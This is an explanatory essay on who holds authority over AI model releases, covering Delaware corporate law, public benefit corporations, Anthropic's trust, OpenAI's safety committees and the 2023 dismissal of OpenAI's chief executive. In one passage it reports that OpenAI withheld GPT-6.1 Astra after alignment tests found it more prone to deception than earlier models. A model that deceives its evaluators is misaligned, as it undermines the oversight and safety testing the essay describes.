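# Mission-bound trusts and nonprofit safety committees as authorities over AI model releases

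## Who decides on a model's release, and what power an outside body can have over it

An AI company that has trained a new model must decide whether to release it to the public through an app, to businesses that build on it, or to a few selected customers. *Release authority* is the power to make or block that decision. In an ordinary company, managers hold it. They answer to a board of directors, who answer to shareholders, who gain when the model sells. Two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), have given some power to people outside this chain so that somebody without a stake in sales can stop a dangerous model. In the full sense, an *insulated body* is one whose members gain nothing from the company's profits and cannot be elected or removed by shareholders. Such a body's power over a launch depends mostly on company law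 and on the order in which the company makes its decisions.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Anthropic and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board runs the company or directs those who run it, unless the company's charter, the founding document filed with the state, provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them, with or without a reason. Anthropic explains in the post introducing its own arrangements that the board selects and oversees the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Launching a product is ordinary management, so the decision reaches the board only if the directors have reserved it for themselves or managers choose to bring it to them.

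Shareholders therefore have less say over any single decision than one might expect owners to have. A recent Delaware case illustrates this. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, needed cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. According to the complaint, whose facts the court had to accept at that stage, stockholders holding more than half of the company wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. A committee of three directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote, and Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, dismissed the suit that followed. Majority owners can ordinarily replace a board, but this deal would cut the combined stake of everyone except the two lenders from 74.5% to 15%, reducing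 their voting power accordingly.

Shareholders' voting power need not match their economic stake. A company can issue several classes of shares, and its charter can give one class the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes such an arrangement in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% and belongs to Founder LLC, through which the seven co-founders vote. A single Class T share elects and removes a majority of the board. Neither the Class F nor the Class T share carries any economic rights. Share classes can therefore separate control from ownership, but they do not require whoever has control to pursue any particular goal.

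Directors' choices are limited by their *fiduciary duty*, the legal obligation to act for the people whose affairs they manage and not for themselves. Delaware's official guide to its corporate law, *The Delaware Way*, lists two such duties, loyalty and care, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. In an ordinary company, as Cook restates the law, directors must aim at long-term value for stockholders and may serve other people's interests only as a means to that end. Such a board could still hold back a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, and courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The board's decision would be harder to justify if it expected the harm to fall entirely on people with no connection to the company.

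### Three legal forms with a purpose

The *public benefit corporation* (PBC) removes that difficulty. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic writes that this form allows its board to weigh harm to outsiders when deciding whether to deploy a system, but does not make directors accountable to those outsiders.

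Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit would help, and only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over the balance. Directors meet their duty on a decision involving the balance if the decision is informed and disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. MPower was a PBC too, and Cook's ruling of July 2026, the first on what the directors of such a company owe, relied on this protection. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) interpret the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility. (Simmerman also worked on Anthropic's trust as outside counsel.) The case concerned a financing, and nobody has yet tested the rule on a product launch. If the reasoning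 carries over, it protects a board whether it withholds a profitable model or releases a risky one, which leaves the directors to decide how cautious to be.

A *nonprofit corporation* has no shareholders. Members or a governing body take the place of stockholders and directors, and the organisation exists for its stated mission. It can own and control a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. The state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit form does not by itself keep the controlling body separate from the company it controls. As a condition of not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, the Attorney General had to secure a commitment that at least two of the nonprofit's directors would stay off the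 company's board.

In a *purpose trust*, trustees hold property to achieve an aim rather than to benefit named persons. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reprints, accepts any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. Because there is no beneficiary to complain, an "enforcer" can hold the trustees to the purpose. The trust document can name the enforcer, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint one. Trustees have a say in a company only through the property the trust owns. For example, if the trust owns a share that carries votes for directors, the trustees can cast those votes.

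### From the end of training to launch

Heron is a hypothetical model that finishes training on day 0, and the company plans to launch it on day 42. The steps below follow OpenAI's published procedure, but the dates are made up.

Staff first test whether Heron could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for such abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. One that reaches "Critical" needs them while still in development, and development must halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would suffice. The testers cannot stop Heron themselves, but their results can trigger a rule that requires others to halt its development before the question of release comes up.

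The rule leaves a good deal to judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers the company's legal obligations, describes routine tests as proxies and the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. If Heron scores just above the line for cyberattacks on day 12, somebody still has to decide whether it has really crossed the threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

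At OpenAI that question goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. On day 24 the group advises against launching Heron, but this does not stop the launch. On day 27 the executives consider the advice, which they may approve or reject. They are the first people in the process who can stop Heron simply by refusing. Under the written rules the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, but its own managers decide whether the risk is acceptable. They can also approve the model for use inside the company, where it may be in use well before day 42.

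It is uncertain how closely OpenAI's practice still matches these documents. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage.

The board is the last body to hear about Heron before launch. If the directors have reserved no decisions for themselves, they get a briefing on day 38 and the release goes ahead. They may also have set up a committee to review launches. Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers over the business, so a committee of two or three people may have full authority to stop a model or may only read reports about it. The company launches Heron on day 42. It can still switch the model off later if it runs on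 the company's own servers, though by then customers depend on it. If the company has published Heron's weights, the files that make up the model, nobody can recall them.

Neither shareholders nor a trust that can only vote for directors has a role in this process. An outside body that wants to affect Heron needs its own role between day 0 and day 42, or power over someone who has one.

### Four kinds of power over the decision

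The mildest power is *advice*, the right to receive reports, ask questions and make recommendations. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic handles dangerous capabilities, gives the company's trust several such rights. According to Anthropic's summary of the change (2026), the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Advice can reach an executive within the hour and takes almost no effort to give, but it stops Heron only if the executive agrees. It still has some legal weight, because PBC directors' legal protection depends on their decisions being informed, and a board that never read a written warning on file would find that harder to show.

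*Dismissal power*, the power to remove the chief executive, normally belongs to the board, which can use it quickly. Unless a company's rules require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough on a board of seven. The directors can even act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. But dismissal leaves Heron's launch scheduled until somebody cancels it, and an interim chief executive may see no reason to. Dismissal is also very disruptive, since the company loses its leader over one decision and has to explain this to its staff, investors and customers. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can also order a delay, which is less disruptive. Dismissal matters when the chief executive would ignore such an order, or when the directors no longer trust what he tells them. The threat of dismissal may have more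 effect than dismissal itself, provided that the chief executive believes it.

A body with *appointment power* elects and removes the company's directors and decides nothing else directly, so it can affect a launch only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that, under the prospectus, Anthropic's trust can replace most of the board but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. To stop Heron against the will of the sitting directors, the trustees would have to remove some of them, find replacements, and wait for the new majority to instruct the managers. The votes might take a day, but finding capable people who will join a board in the middle of a fight takes longer, quite possibly more than 42 days. Anthropic spent a year choosing its first trustees, though no launch was waiting on them. The trustees also cannot dictate the outcome, because the new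 directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders and must make up their own minds.

Appointment power looks much better over several years. A body that fills the board with careful people long before anyone trains Heron gives up very little and ends up with directors who hold every direct power. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind, since it wrote that it expected its board, not the trust, to make the consequential decisions.

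The last kind is the *approval right*, under which a given action requires the holder's consent. Such rights are common in finance. In the MPower case, the company needs written consent from both lenders before it issues stock, takes on debt, merges, changes its corporate documents or the size of its board, hires or fires managers, or starts bankruptcy proceedings. Nothing obvious prevents a company from adding the release of a model to such a list, and the Delaware Code allows a charter to transfer powers of the board to other persons. An approval right would stop Heron at once and leave everybody in their jobs, but the company would lose revenue and competitors would gain ground. The holder must decide again for every model, so it needs enough knowledge and staff to judge each one on its merits.

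A power to halt a release is similar to an approval right, but the two differ when the holder does not act. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Under a power like this, the launch proceeds unless the holder objects, whereas an approval right requires the holder to agree first. If the holder has not heard about Heron or cannot decide, the model is released under a power to halt but not under an approval right.

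There is a real example of each of the three stronger powers. OpenAI's board used its dismissal power in November 2023. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, has appointment power and keeps it as the company goes public. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to halt a release, on terms agreed with two state attorneys general.

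### What makes a power meaningful

Five conditions determine whether any of these powers would work when needed. Each can be partly met, but if one is not met at all, the power fails, however well the others are met.

An outside body first needs a legal right that covers the decision in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company's committee "provides oversight" of the leadership's decisions, a phrase that would also fit a purely advisory body. The commitments that Delaware's Attorney General obtained are much firmer. They let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

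The people whom the power restrains must also not be able to take it away easily. The trust's right to briefings is in a policy that Anthropic revised three times between late February and late May 2026. Its right to elect directors is in the charter, which is harder to change. But under the original terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

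The holders must also be independent, but the legal standard for independence is weaker than the idea of an insulated body requires. Owning stock in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the public benefit, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director can therefore be legally "disinterested" and still profit from Heron's launch.

A committee needs information early enough to act on it. If it hears about Heron's test results on day 41, it can hardly use whatever right it has. Delaware law sensibly protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but this means a board can properly base its view of a model on reports from the people who want to launch it. Access rights help, such as the right of Anthropic's trustees to request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, although the company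 can withhold some of it, for instance to keep customers' data confidential.

Finally, an order to stop Heron works only if executives pass it on and engineers carry it out. If they do not, the remedy is to go to court, which can be slow. The MPower stockholders sued in August 2025, more than four months after the board had approved the deal, and asked for a fast hearing. The judge refused within about two weeks. Heron needs six weeks, but the ruling in that case came in July 2026, almost a year after the filing.

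## The argument for keeping shareholders out of release decisions

Legal powers over releases are worth having only if the people who hold them would decide better than the company would on its own. The argument that they would has five premises:

1. The release of a model can harm people who have no dealings with the company.
2. People who share in the company's profits give that harm too little weight.
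3. People with no share in the profits weigh it better.
4. A company can give such people effective power over its releases.
5. When one company holds a model back, the total harm goes down.

The argument depends on all of these premises. If the premise about total harm is false, for example, even a wise and powerful committee would cost its company money without protecting anyone.

### A launch that pays the company and costs everyone else

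The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company that trained Heron can launch it on day 42 or delay it for more safety work and lose $2 billion in profit. Launching on day 42 carries a 0.5% chance of $1 trillion in harm, say from an attack that Heron helps someone carry out. The extra work would remove this risk. The company could pay the victims at most $100 billion before it ran out of money.

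| | Cost of delay | Expected cost of launching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 billion | 0.5% of $100 billion = $0.5 billion | Launch |
| Everyone together | $2 billion | 0.5% of $1 trillion = $5 billion | Delay |

Launching Heron makes financial sense for the company, but a delay would be better for everyone together, including the company. The two calculations differ because the company could never pay $900 billion of the damage from a disaster. Economists call such a cost an *externality* because it falls on people outside the transaction. The company would delay only if it put the chance of disaster above 2%, but for everyone together a delay is worth the cost if the chance is above 0.2%. Even careful and honest people at the company could therefore launch Heron when a delay would be better overall.

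The $100 billion figure is roughly realistic for a leading AI company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The market values the company at more than $1 trillion, but it could not pay victims nearly that much, because its shares would be worth far less after a disaster it caused.

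The law can do only part of this job, which leaves a role for trustees. Making companies pay for the harm they cause does not help much here, because the company in the example already expects to lose everything it has if disaster strikes, and it still prefers to launch. Regulation that forbids dangerous releases could work, but regulation is never complete. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make this point in work that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes as its starting point. They add that some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to clean up. For example, not burning coal is more efficient than scrubbing its pollution out of the air. A model whose weights are public is an extreme case, since nobody can recall it.

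A better objection is that delay harms outsiders too. If Heron's users would gain $4 billion more from it than they pay, a delay costs everyone $6 billion in total, and the launch is the right choice after all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September 2026 essay that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". The premise is still true, because it is only that a release *can* harm outsiders. But a body with power over releases should then also count what people lose by waiting, which a body whose only task is to prevent disasters may not do.

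### What a share in the profits does to judgment

Most shareholders can expect to gain from launching Heron rather than delaying it, even though a large enough disaster would hurt them along with the rest of the public. The launch brings the company an expected net gain of $1.5 billion. The expected uncompensated harm is $4.5 billion, or about 56 cents per person if spread evenly across 8 billion people. If the company is worth $1 trillion, anyone who owns more than about $375 of its stock can expect to gain more than they lose.

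The objection works better for investors who own a little of everything. An index fund with 5% of every listed company gains $75 million from the launch, but if $300 billion of the damage would fall on the other companies it owns, its expected loss there is also $75 million. If the damage to those companies would be any greater, the fund should prefer the delay. So the owners with the worst incentives are those with most of their wealth in this one company, and at an AI company these are mainly founders and staff.

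*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* turns this into a criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies abandon their social commitments. In their account, a small shareholder whose vote will not change the outcome feels no responsibility for it and sells to whichever bidder promises the most profit. Boards that fear such a bid then pursue profit themselves. The Harvard chapter argues that at AI companies the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold valuable equity and whom the company cannot do without. Skilled researchers can leave, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. The chapter concludes that the two companies, by insulating their boards from shareholders, may have addressed the wrong source of pressure.

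The sums at stake for staff have grown considerably since then. In February 2024, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion. By November 2026, NPR reports, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each.

If equity is the problem, a company could change how it pays people instead of who decides. The Harvard chapter considers giving staff more shares when the company meets its safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. But these share awards usually run for three years, and some dangers may take decades to appear. The chapter also discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. The money raised would let it pay people in cash instead of stock, but few investors want the bonds. Somebody also has to judge whether the company has met its safety goals. The chapter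 suggests that an external referee like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy, so a company that changed how it pays people would probably still need an insulated body.

The best evidence against the premise is that profit-seeking companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after tests showed how well it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that in September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The cancellation came just before OpenAI's developer event, and some users promised to move to Anthropic.

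People with large stakes can be careful, and the example allows for that. A company that puts the risk above 2% will delay, and so will one that expects a bad release to ruin its reputation. But when the risk is between 0.2% and 2%, releasing the model serves the company's interest and not the public's. Nobody can measure whether Heron's chance of causing a disaster is 0.1% or 0.5%. Conscientious people will disagree about it, and someone with $44 million in company stock has a strong incentive to believe the lower number.

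### Whether people without a stake decide better

Taking away a person's share in the profits removes a reason to neglect the harm without giving them a reason to study it. A trustee on a fixed fee earns the same whether Heron launches or not, and may prefer to avoid trouble. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that they may do too little, because founders, investors and equity-paid employees all press them to release the product. They argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody, and damage both the investors and the mission. The evidence for the second danger is OpenAI's board in 2023 and a dispute at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only two companies that Fried and Reiter count as having had fully insulated guardians. These cases show that the danger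 is real, but they are too few to show how common it is.

Making trustees and safety committees answer to investors would bring back the pressure they are there to resist. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies this problem in Anthropic's trust, whose terms let the company and large, long-standing stockholders sue to enforce it. Stockholders might sue trustees for harming the company, but presumably not for allowing the release of an unsafe but profitable model.

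The guardians could answer to an outside body. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) cite Carlsberg as an extreme example of an *industrial foundation*, a nonprofit that holds a controlling interest in an ordinary business. Most such foundations choose their own directors, but Danish law requires them to publish annual reports and puts them under government supervision.

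Industrial foundations also provide a much larger sample than two companies. They control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Their directors receive fixed pay with no stock options, and shareholders cannot vote them out. Directors of foundations that control listed companies earn about a third of what listed companies pay their own directors. Standard economic theory would predict lazy oversight and poor results from this arrangement.

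The results of foundation ownership are rather good. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the others. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. It measured how often managers left, how much the companies borrowed, how long they lasted, and how they scored on an index of long-term behaviour in investment, employment and financing.

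After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, they found that foundation-owned companies financed 11 percentage points more of their assets with the owners' money instead of debt, and lost managers less often. A foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Part of that gap exists because founders usually give a foundation a company that is already well established. The difference on the long-term index was small, 0.48 against 0.46 on a scale that runs to 1.

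An owner who wants the company to exist in forty years has a reason to be cautious even if he doesn't care about outsiders. If the company launches four models a year and each carries Heron's 0.5% chance of a disaster that bankrupts it, the chance of bankruptcy over ten years is about 18%. Unlike a foundation, a shareholder who plans to sell next spring can ignore most of that risk.

It is harder to tell whether such owners also protect outsiders. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies and scored each foundation on how strongly its set-up leads the directors to concentrate on the company's performance, especially its profitability. Companies under high-scoring foundations did better. Hansmann and Thomsen favor the explanation that directors come to identify with their role as stand-ins for the founder. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will work hard at a role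 without a financial reward, but these directors' role was to make the company succeed. The Danish data do not show whether a trustee whose role is to protect the public would work as hard. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will identify with their role in the same way, because their terms last only one year and two of them left early.

The closest evidence on outsiders comes from Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the difference in overall ratings at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points,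 in a sample from 28 countries. This fits the premise, although promising larger emissions cuts is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the company's main product.

Much of this research has had support from the kind of institution it studies. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project behind their 2018 paper. *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) lists a further grant to Thomsen of about 1 million kroner from the Carlsberg Foundation. The findings may well be right, but they would be more convincing if researchers with other funders confirmed them.

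Trustees may also lack the competence to judge a release. A retired judge or the head of a charity may have excellent motives but not know whether Heron can help build a weapon. They can hire experts, as boards do in every industry, and the Danish companies seem to do well under directors who are a step removed from the business. But a foundation director who misjudges the market for a drug finds out within a year or two. A trustee who accepts a 0.5% risk will see nothing go wrong 199 times out of 200, and one who blocks a release may never learn whether the delay was necessary. People get better at decisions when they see how earlier ones turned out, and trustees of an AI company will seldom get that feedback.

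### Whether a company can give them effective power

The Novo Nordisk Foundation recently showed how quickly the power to appoint directors can be used. According to BioPharma Dive, the foundation owns 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and holds 70% of the votes through its holding company. On 21 October 2025 it proposed replacing more than half of the company's board. The existing board had offered a gradual renewal, but the foundation wanted more. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that on 14 November the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down, and the shareholders elected the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board.

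The process took 24 days, compared with Heron's 42. It helped that the foundation had its candidates ready when it made its proposal, and that it had someone who knew the business. Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. An insulated body at an AI company could most easily find such a person among the company's former executives, who are also the people most likely to own its stock.

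The foundation's motive was commercial. Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the market for obesity drugs, where Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly. Most other shareholders presumably wanted better sales too, and staff had little reason to resist. The case shows that votes can change a board quickly, but it doesn't show what happens when the new board wants to sell less.

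Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried something closer to an approval right. Its Oversight Board hears appeals over posts that the company has removed or left up. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already given if it dislikes a ruling. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but need not follow them. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to its indefinite length, and the company then set a two-year term. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the board could only criticise the haste of the changes afterwards.

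Meta gave its Oversight Board binding power over decisions that each cost the company little, and kept for itself the decisions that affect the whole business. Releasing a model is the second kind of decision. The Oversight Board is good evidence that a company will obey outsiders it has appointed and paid for, but weak evidence that it will do so when billions of dollars are at stake.

DeepMind's founders tried to obtain stronger protection and failed. After Google bought their London AI laboratory in 2014, they spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its research, so it had little to gain from giving up control. Founders can demand much more before they sell. OpenAI began as a nonprofit,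 and Anthropic wrote its trust into the company's charter while it was still private and investors were competing to invest.

Even a body with secure votes may lack power over people who can leave. The Harvard chapter's point about staff and suppliers matters most here, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023. An order to hold back Heron will work only if enough employees accept it, and those with valuable stock have a reason not to.

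Founders with voting control don't have this difficulty to the same degree. They know the technology, their staff trust them, and no shareholder can vote them down, so one may ask why a company needs outsiders at all. A founder who worries about disasters at all could also easily afford to give up the gain from launching on time. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR, or around 2% of the company. In the Heron example, a 2% owner gains $30 million from launching on time, roughly 0.15% of a $20 billion fortune.

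The stock market could raise that price, though. If news of the delay made the shares fall by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that when a safety decision hurts profits, the stock price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. Founders can also change their minds. OpenAI's founders set out to develop AI without a focus on profit, but added for-profit parts a few years later when they concluded that they could not compete without more capital. Founder control works as long as these founders stay careful, and an insulated body is meant for when they stop. The two are therefore better together than either is alone, provided that the founders cannot remove the body when it disagrees with them.

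### When rivals release anyway

Even if the first four premises hold and an insulated body stops Heron, a competitor may release a similar model a few weeks later. How much that release undermines the decision depends on the kind of harm.

If the danger is that the model itself does something destructive, each release adds its own risk. Two models that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster make one almost 1% likely, and holding Heron back removes Heron's share of the risk whatever the rival does. If the danger is that the model gives attackers an ability they lacked, one release is enough. Suppose Heron's 0.5% risk is spread evenly over the year after launch, and a rival will offer the same ability without safeguards in three months. Waiting then avoids only the risk from those three months. That reduction is worth $1.25 billion, but the delay costs $2 billion. The company would need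 a lead of nearly five months for the delay to break even.

A delay could make things worse if customers move to a less careful company, because the careful one would then have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Jackson expects similar trouble after OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic might want to take advantage of the gap, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which are behind, have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

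Supporters of insulated bodies can reply that rivals do not always rush to release a competing model. A company that withholds a model and explains why also warns its competitors, who may find the same fault in their own systems. The heads of the leading companies at least talk as if they want to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the current rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. Such statements are easy to make, however, and Anthropic's record is less reassuring than it first appears. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic to delay Mythos, but at a time when they felt they were "leading the pack". Within three months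 of restricting Mythos, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards.

So the premise about total harm is true for some releases and false for others, and a body that ignores competitors will get some decisions wrong. The body has to know how far ahead the company is as well as how dangerous the model is. It mostly has to guess at the company's lead, because companies hide their unreleased models from each other.

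A rule that bound every company would remove the problem, so many legal scholars regard insulated bodies as a stopgap. Tallarita argued after OpenAI's crisis, in an article quoted by Board Agenda (2023), that no innovation in corporate governance can be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ends with a similar warning against leaving serious dangers to private arrangements. Jackson thinks OpenAI decided correctly on GPT-6.1 Astra but should never have been the one to decide. But somebody has to decide on each model until governments do, and Tallarita grants that good corporate governance can help in the meantime.

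## The power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The directors had nearly every legal advantage an outside body could have. The case is a better test of the power to dismiss than of authority over releases, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

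### A nonprofit board above a capped-profit company

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit company in 2019 and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned and governed the for-profit arm, OpenAI Global, LLC, as Goldman (2025) explains in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might be wise to treat their money as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without a vote or a seat on the board.

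The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to make money for investors, and shareholders could not vote them out because the directors chose their own colleagues and successors. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had seen it as "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

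By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were outsiders and held no equity in the company. These three fit the definition of an insulated body, but they were only half of the board and needed an employee's vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever voted with them. He owned equity in OpenAI but later said under oath that he had not worried about losing it.

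That majority was new. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had for at least a year considered removing Altman, but had thought it impossible while most directors were friendly to Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The board had the power to dismiss Altman all along, but nobody could use it until the board's membership changed.

OpenAI did not need its board's approval to release a model. New models went to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee with Microsoft, and managers decided when to launch. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, the directors could still have ordered a delay if they were told about the launch in time.

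### What the directors heard about launches

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She said so on a podcast, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports, and again in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who followed the trial for The Verge, report that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about hearing nothing beforehand.

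Managers may honestly have thought that ChatGPT was too minor to bring to the board. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, it ran on a model from a family that customers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to matter much. But if that was their reason, the directors heard only about launches that managers considered important, and the managers misjudged the most important launch in the company's history. Toner drew a different lesson in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, where she said that the episode shows how fast AI companies make decisions when they are under pressure from competitors.

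The complaints about GPT-4 are more serious because they concern the safety process. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. A false report of approval can damage oversight more than no report, because a director who believes the committee has approved a feature has no reason to ask about it.

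Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a similar incident under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth. The model seems to have been GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's memo to the directors described the same dispute.

It is much less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyers claimed that it was, and their paid expert, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, testified that no nonprofit board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer based his opinion on facts he had been asked to assume. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had heard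 the story from Murati and had never checked it with the company's lawyer.

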